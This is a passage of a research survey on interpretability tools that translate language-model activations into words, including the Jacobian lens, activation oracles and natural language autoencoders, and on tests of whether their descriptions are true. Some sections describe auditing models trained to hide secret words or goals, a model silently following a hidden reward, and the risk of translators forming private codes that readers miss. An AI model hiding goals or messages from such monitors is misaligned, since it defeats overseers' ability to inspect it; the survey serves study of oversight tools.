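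where W_U is the model's own table for turning a final activation into word scores, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers read the words at the top of the list.

Suppose activations had two numbers and that, in the final layer, the first was the score for "spider" and the second the score for "legs". Suppose also that J_ℓ had the rows (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1). The logit lens would read the activation (0, 1) as "legs". The Jacobian lens would first multiply it by J_ℓ, which gives (0.9, 0.1), and so would read it as "spider".

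The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combinations of word directions could rebuild any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, because about that many were active at a time. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts make sense from about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next word. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features lined up with it, and the rest were mostly about syntax and other low-level details.

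### Reasoning that the model does not write down

This small part of the activation has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activation's strength along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, changing nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

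Swapping the intermediate word "spider" took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer "8" did, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer.

A further test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. Without using the lens, the researchers built a direction for each unspoken word by averaging activations from prompts that implied the word in different ways. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which usually held 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they kept the word's J-space values fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per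 cent of questions, so most of its effect had come from later layers writing the word back into the J-space.

A model can use the same word direction to answer different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But in a wider set of 192 swaps, only 76 succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words that the lens had barely detected before the swap, especially number words.

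Many other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest word directions throughout the text reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests. With those directions removed, the model also solved maths problems much better if it could write out its steps.

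The lens's list can leave out part of a world state even while the model is using it. When the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But the lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked for the count or for something that depended on it.

The list also leaves out binding, so it could contain Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru without showing who lives where. Because each direction belongs to a single token, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are noise or content they fail to recognise. Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into sentences, can express relations such as who lives where, but their output is more likely to include invented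 claims.

Outside tests support the basic method, with some reservations. *J-Space* (2026), a community article, applied the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to a small Gemma 3 model as it completed a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article notes that the lenses' word lists are crowded with related words, fragments and translations, and that some words are ambiguous. Viswanath took the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space, added it to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and asked the model whether it detected an added thought. The model said it did not, but Viswanath reports that the addition still had causal effects. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that nothing relevant is happening.

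The researchers named their paper after global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache regard the results as strong evidence that the model makes information available in this way, but also note large differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of autonomous recurrent activity.

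### Concepts without a name

Labels for neurons and dictionary features, like the readouts of the Jacobian lens, rely on existing words. In 2023, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn concepts without such words from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions linked to its choice of moves, and kept those that were unusual in human play and that another network could learn from example positions.

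Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in those positions, they did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. So experts can learn something from a network's internal concepts even when nobody can name them. But the study involved only four people, and a chess network instead of a language model. The grandmasters also learned from moves they could analyse for themselves. Most directions in a language model's activations come with no such examples, and few people have a grandmaster's level of expertise in whatever those directions represent.

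## Translating activations into sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words leaves out, so researchers have trained language models to take activations as input and describe them in prose. A model without this training can occasionally do the same. A researcher takes an activation from a model, inserts it into a copy of that model in place of a word's embedding (the list of numbers that first represents the word), and asks the copy what the activation means. The answers are often unreliable because an activation from a middle layer is quite unlike the embeddings the copy normally receives there.

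### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026, first released in 2024) trained such a copy, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about activations. They needed training activations for which they already knew some correct answers, so they produced them by giving the target model an instruction. In one example, the model receives "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" and replies "It be blue, matey". The decoder receives activations from this exchange and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and it learns to answer "Like a pirate".

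In some examples, the researchers withheld the activations at the instruction, because the decoder could otherwise pick out the word "pirate" there. The activations at the question about the sky still carry traces of the instruction. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the dataset's 16,732 examples. The main experiments took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserted them at the start of the decoder.

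In one test, a hidden instruction told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The decoder had only the activations from the user's side of the conversation, but it led to the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which had the text of both sides. A method that used an untrained copy did 77.3 points worse than the decoder. The activations help most when the text is ambiguous, such as when a reply that hints at codebreaking could come from Claude Shannon or Alan Turing. On an easier list that also included politicians and fictional characters, the decoder's lead over GPT-4 was only 2.7 points. Barez and colleagues caution that such a decoder may not generalise beyond the kind of activations it was trained on.

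### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to improve generalisation by using more varied training data, with about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training data | What the oracle has to do | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
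| Hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
| Classification | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | Produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations | The text itself |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

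The oracle's prompt names the layer, has a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and ends with the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5), the same length as h, and adds it to h to get (3, 9). This rescaling lets the oracle take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, at a consistent strength. Pan and colleagues had replaced the decoder's own numbers instead of adding to them, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

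They then tested the oracles on models trained to hide something, including secret-word models like the one Cywiński and colleagues had trained. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the ordinary version of each model. The secret word did not appear in the text, but the oracles named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four auditing tasks, they matched or beat the best earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three of the tasks they also matched or beat every method that only questions the model.

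In another test, the researchers trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracles for that person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. So the oracles can recover some knowledge that is absent from the text, but most of their answers in these tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when they have little evidence.

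### Vague answers and guessed text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to disprove, and confidently made up details when asked for them. Many of their successes could also come from what the paper calls text inversion. Context prediction trains an oracle to guess the words near an activation, so it can answer a question from those words rather than from anything else the activation represents. For example, if it recovers "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", it can infer where the apple is, as an overly powerful probe could, even if the target model never did.

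Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the problem to the questions about hidden instructions. They suspected that the activations often don't contain the answers, in which case training rewards guessing. The questions also concern details of a prompt and not the model's own reasoning. The researchers made four changes to the recipe:

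1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new questions. It split a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only.
2. The oracle read five neighbouring layers at once, a little past the middle of the model, instead of one.
3. For context prediction, text that the target model had written replaced web text.
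4. The researchers doubled the strength at which they added the activations.

Together, these changes raised the score on the researchers' own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. Answers became more concrete, although the new questions at first led to more invented details, probably because the oracle's answers contained more specific claims. Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use, and say they still often produce invented claims.

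They also found that some earlier failures came from the scoring. The original oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, so on a test about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) it was right only half the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in a true case than in a false one 83 per cent of the time. Repeating a question and checking whether the answers agree also helps. In a version of the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of single answers were correct. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed word was correct 94.3 per cent of the time, but that much agreement occurred in only about a fifth of cases.

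### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle has to learn from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that tests a description by having another model try to rebuild the activation from it. Similarly, people can check a translation into Japanese by having someone else translate it back.

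Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains the activation in place of one token's embedding and asks for four or five short snippets describing it. The reconstructor then turns this text back into an activation without access to the original.

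The reconstructor has only the first ℓ layers of the model. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its activation at the last token into the estimate ĥ. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain that this conversion is needed because the reconstructor's activation comes from processing a description rather than the original text, so it lies in a different region of activation space from the target.

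Training adjusts both models to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, rescaled to length 1. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always returning the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

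FVE compares lists of numbers, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text reports 70 per cent of the facts in the activation. An important fact may account for little of the variation in those numbers. The J-space, for example, holds at most a tenth of the variation, so a description could leave out the J-space and still score 0.9.

### How the two models learn

Training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because a copy used as the verbalizer has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose, because the reconstructor had learned to use the garbled text.

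Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. For a text that stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", partway through the name of a Korean chronicle, Opus wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus was given only the text, so its summaries are educated guesses about what the activations contain.

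The main stage of training needs no summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its numbers to bring each estimate closer to the original. The error can't flow back to the verbalizer in the same way, because the text between them consists of separate words that can't change by tiny amounts. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, in which each description earns a reward of

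−‖h − ĥ‖²

If three descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

With this reward alone, the verbalizer could drift into a private code that only the reconstructor can use. Training therefore subtracts a penalty,

β × average of log(p_now / p_start)

where p_now is the probability that the verbalizer gives to a description it has written, and p_start is the probability it would have given to the same description just after the warm start. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A string of garble would have been very improbable after the warm start, so it is costly. In an openly released recipe for Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01. The penalty and the warm start seem to work. When Fraser-Taliente and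 colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the text means.

For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8. It grew roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps. Pairs for open models reach similar levels. For example, the pair that includes the publicly downloadable verbalizer *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* has an FVE of 0.752.

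The descriptions read like hurried notes. In one case, Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and was about to write the second. The description of its activation at the line break begins "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" and repeatedly mentions a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit". But the description also quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

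Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Chalnev's version for Qwen3-8B starts from a simplified form of activation-oracle training instead of summaries. It rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original.

### Asking a question or reading a description

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that oracles learn from questions whose answers people know, while autoencoders need outside descriptions only for the warm start.

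| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | One or more activations and a question | One activation |
| The user gets | An answer to the question | A general description |
| Training cost | 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, 90 for one with 70 billion | About 580 GPU-hours for a model with 27 billion, after the warm start |
| Layers read | One of three depths in the original version, five neighbouring layers in the improved one | One, usually about two-thirds of the way through |

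A user can ask an oracle directly where the apple is, while an autoencoder's description may not mention it. But a question gives the oracle a cue. If someone asks whether the apple is in Box 1, the oracle could plausibly guess "yes" whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a fact is stronger evidence when it appears in a description that nobody prompted. They also found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10 per cent. Descriptions are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to ask.

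If researchers know what they are looking for, a probe is usually better than a description. Chalnev compared the two on six yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text was in the past tense, and the probe did better on all six. In a test on multiplications with two-digit answers, a linear probe read the first digit from the activation without error, but only 52 per cent of the descriptions contained that digit.

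An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Reading one layer also misses information that is clearer in other layers. For six models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's basic autoencoder revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer than one from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They have since built a version that reads activations from 28 layers.

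The two methods can be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles by training them further on the dataset from Pan and colleagues. These oracles did better than ones trained on that dataset alone. But more autoencoder training didn't reliably improve them, and training to reproduce the preceding words, which takes less compute, often worked about as well as autoencoder training.

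### What the reward leaves out

The reconstruction reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, not on whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the text doesn't even have to be about the activation's content. Copying the original text would earn a high reward, because the reconstructor could process it much as the target model did. The length limit rules out complete copies of long texts, but descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input.

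Chalnev's results show how a description can be wrong about a situation and still earn a high reward. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Such descriptions keep the structure of the event but get the world state wrong. Yet when Chalnev turned descriptions back into activations, the closest match among 1,000 originals was the right one 95.7 per cent of the time. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

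*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries, and almost all its claims were still false after training. However, the false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part seems to matter most for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, but it still shows that a high FVE is not evidence that the rest of a description is true.

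## Tests of whether the translations are true

A translator can get a high reconstruction score with mostly false text, so researchers have to test the text in other ways. They compare its claims with the passage the target model processed, edit the text and see how the target model's behaviour changes, or measure whether the text improves predictions about the target model. In most of these tests another language model reads the translation, so the results depend partly on how well that model interprets it.

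### Claims checked against the source text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions of activations from Claude Opus 4.6 as it processed ordinary passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and checked them against the passage. Broad claims were plausible more often than specific ones. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share was 64 per cent for claims about a theme, 28 per cent for claims about a named entity and 24 per cent for claims about a detail. One description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

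Repeated claims were also more likely to be true. The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim in the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs. A repeated claim can still be false, because activations at neighbouring tokens are similar and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

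They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting those related to the passage did more damage. Even so, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training. The effects were noisy enough that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

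Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged each claim, counting it as supported if the passage stated or implied it. Between 76 and 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the text. One passage said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description from a Qwen autoencoder correctly referred to a person's real name but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

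Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own with the standard recipe and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the same trend for Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged plausible fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. The final figure is close to the 7.4 per cent of claims that Lek's judge found supported in Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model. Anthropic's researchers had found no such increase in confabulation, so it may depend on the target model or the training setup.

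Reconstruction training does remove some kinds of falsehood. In another run, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary used in the warm start. Within 100 training steps, the sentence was gone from all the descriptions. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim that varies with the passage can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

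Mostly false descriptions can still be informative. Using only a description from one of the released autoencoders, Lek's judge picked the passage's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A harder test used pairs of similar passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with a question like "Who lent the book?" The score for each passage was

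log(p_right / p_other)

where p_right is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after reading the passage's own description, and p_other is the probability after reading the description of the other passage. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A description that mentions only that someone lent a book would score 0. During training, average scores rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4, so the descriptions came to contain more of what distinguished one situation from the other. Most of this rise came from the other passage's description misleading the judge more. The right description helped less, typically raising the probability of the correct answer from 50 per cent to somewhere between 70 and 80.

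Comparing claims with the text can't fully test a translation, because a model's record of a situation can itself be wrong. If a model wrongly represents the hat as gone from Box 3, an accurate translation would contradict the text, and the judge would count it as an error. That can hardly explain three invented names in one description, but it does make the error rates an inexact measure of how well a translation matches the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which proposes training the target model to make its states easier to decode, uses a stricter standard that requires each claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it. Lek's judge also skipped claims about the model's hidden computation, because the passage can't confirm or refute them, although these are often the claims people most want to check.

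People have played a small part in this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their Haiku judge sometimes misclassified claims. In a separate test of whether descriptions show that a model is aware of being tested, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 per cent of the time. But they only had to decide whether a description referred to a test, which is easier than deciding whether it was true. There are larger human studies of a related problem. *Beyond Top Activations* used crowd workers to compare automatic methods for describing parts of vision networks, and cut the cost about 40-fold by choosing more informative images and combining the workers' ratings statistically. Similar savings might make large human studies of activation translations affordable.

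### Editing a description

Interventions can test a claim about the model's plans or reasoning, because such a claim predicts how the model should behave if the state changes. The reconstructor makes this easy to try. Researchers edit the description, turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and take the difference Δ. They then add it to the model's real activation h:

h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

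where α sets the strength. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the edit changes the rebuilt activation from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). Δ is then (0.2, −0.2). With α at 0.5, the formula stretches it to length 2.5, or about (1.8, −1.8), and the model continues from (4.8, 2.2).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on the couplet about the carrot, where the description had suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting difference to the activation only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers consider the steering successful only about half the time, because some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house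 of a cat". When they replaced the whole activation with the rebuilt one instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description for the token at the end of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty, and applied the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random direction, and every answer was still a number.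 The edit contained no odd number for the model to copy. However, the original behaviour changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

They take the result as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its situation before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The difference between the two activations carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. On this reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. Applying the same edit and asking the model which of two numbers would earn more could rule out a mere tendency towards odd numbers, but it would not separate a belief from a record of the instructions.

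The outcome of each of these experiments is a rhyme or a number, so nobody has to judge the quality of a description. The experiments are therefore the best evidence that some descriptions capture states the model uses, although they cover only a few prompts.

### Codes that a paraphrase would keep

Training could also teach the verbalizer and reconstructor a private code, so that descriptions contain information people miss. If such a code were developing, paraphrasing, shuffling or translating the descriptions would lower the reconstruction score more as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these changes lowered the score only slightly, and by about the same amount throughout training. Shortening the description to two or three sentences or rewriting it to remove contradictions lowered the score substantially, but the researchers don't take this as a sign of a code,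 because both changes remove information.

The second result suggests that the reconstructor uses some of the contradictory claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests this may be because false claims are related to the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. If descriptions regularly mentioned marbles when a story was about apples, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the activation for apples from "marbles". A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention marbles, so the score would hardly change. The paraphrase test is therefore good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but not against one in the choice of false claims.

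### Whose knowledge the translation contains

A verbalizer's description may be true without showing what the original model knows, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and could recover the input text from the activation, then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with two older methods, the decoder from Pan and colleagues and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that has not been specially trained. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. A program counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the output.

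The researchers first gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this copy and the trained decoder were both right 64 per cent of the time on average, and Patchscopes was right 38 per cent of the time. They then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations. An ordinary model that read only the rebuilt text did about as well as the decoder on average. A translator could therefore pass these tests without learning anything about the target model beyond its input.

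To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model, but not the decoder, on their biographies. The results for the country each person came from show the problem:

| Invented biographies | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Countries that fit the person's name | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 3% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% |

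The decoder did well only when it could guess from the name. For the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original versions better than they matched the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In a reversed test, only the decoder had learned about the invented people, so a faithful translation of the target's activations should have contained none of their details. The decoder still gave the right details 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but the result is consistent with the other results.

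These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not include natural language autoencoders. The later activation oracles did somewhat better on invented biographies, as described earlier, so their answers do reflect some of the target model's own knowledge.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence that autoencoders do more than rebuild the text. They asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen read either the document or only autoencoder descriptions of four to eight of its own activations, taken from random points in the document. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions. Descriptions that only repeated parts of the text should not have been more useful than the whole document.

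The larger Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions much more accurately from the document alone, so the information is hidden only from a model of Qwen's size. It is also unclear where Qwen's inference took place, because the verbalizer might work out the writer's native language itself from traces of the text in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they suspect that having only one activation limits what the verbalizer can infer.

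### Predicting what a model would do

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do in a different situation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested translators this way on behaviour that occurred without special training. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

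The researchers collected many such experiments, most of them based on real user conversations. Each one produced a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change a behaviour. They counted the claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only the transcript. In the others it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

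- An activation oracle answered questions about a chosen part of the transcript.
- A natural language autoencoder described activations at up to 32 tokens per use.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per use.

None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The predictor did use the tools, and they sometimes led it to the right answer, for example by revealing an association the target model had memorised. In other cases they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

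The descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent had autoencoder output stating that the concept caused the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the connection, and could often do so just as well from the transcript.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit with a smaller test. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct answer in the first 30 and beside a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge model then tried to infer whether it had from a description of the activation at the square. The judge's results stopped improving after 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the autoencoder helped.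 Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

Despite these results, the same kinds of tool have clearly helped agents find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model, a task that is mostly a matter of knowing what to look for. The predictors in the newer study were also strong models that could infer a lot from the transcript, so a weaker model or a person might gain more from the descriptions. But a translation that mentions the right concepts does not usually explain why the model acted as it did.

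### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't provide such explanations because it rewards identifying a state rather than explaining it. In their example, the first part of a description identifies a state by the words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second part characterises the state by claiming that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. The table below compares three versions of the second part, using invented reconstruction errors.

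| What the model is supposedly doing | Reconstruction error | Expected result of removing the state |
|---|---|---|
| Softening bad news | 0.10 | Blunter replies |
| Nothing mentioned | 0.10 | No prediction |
| Estimating the reader's social class | 0.11 | Replies that depend less on the reader's class |

If the first version is true, an intervention would show it by making the model's replies blunter. The reconstruction score hardly distinguishes the three versions. Changing the second part affects the score only by changing the rebuilt activation, so a false claim that produces nearly the same activation as a true one scores nearly as well.

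Šekrst and Geld read Anthropic's deletion test in the same way. False claims related to the passage contributed more to reconstruction than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness to the passage instead of truth. The test included only claims about the input text, so it didn't check any claim about what a state does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating a description as a hypothesis and confirming it by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation works for ordinary behaviour but is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as a hidden goal in a deployed model, where nobody independently knows the truth. They also worry that readers will take descriptions as testimony, and they object to the heading Anthropic used to announce the method, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

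The editing experiments are the best reply. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered the rebuilt activation, and steering the model with the difference changed its choice in the expected direction. Words about what a state means can therefore affect both the reconstruction and the model. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence comes from steering, not from the score. They suggest making the experiment a routine check. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

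This check requires only a prediction about a model's behaviour, not independent knowledge of its hidden goal, so it answers part of the worry about deployed models. The objection to using the score as proof still stands. The check will also miss some true claims, since even the well-supported plan to rhyme with "rabbit" changed cleanly only about half the time. Šekrst and Geld want developers to report how often the checkable claims are false and to assume that untested claims are false at least that often.

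### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce false claims by changing the reward. In the standard method, the reconstructor has to make a single best guess at the activation, which can leave useful information unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A correct description that amounts to "horizontal" rules out the last two, but it doesn't improve the average reward for a guess of length 1. Guessing (1, 0) gives a squared error of 0 if the activation is (1, 0) and 4 if it is (−1, 0), which averages 2. Every guess of length 1 has this same average error, with or without the description.

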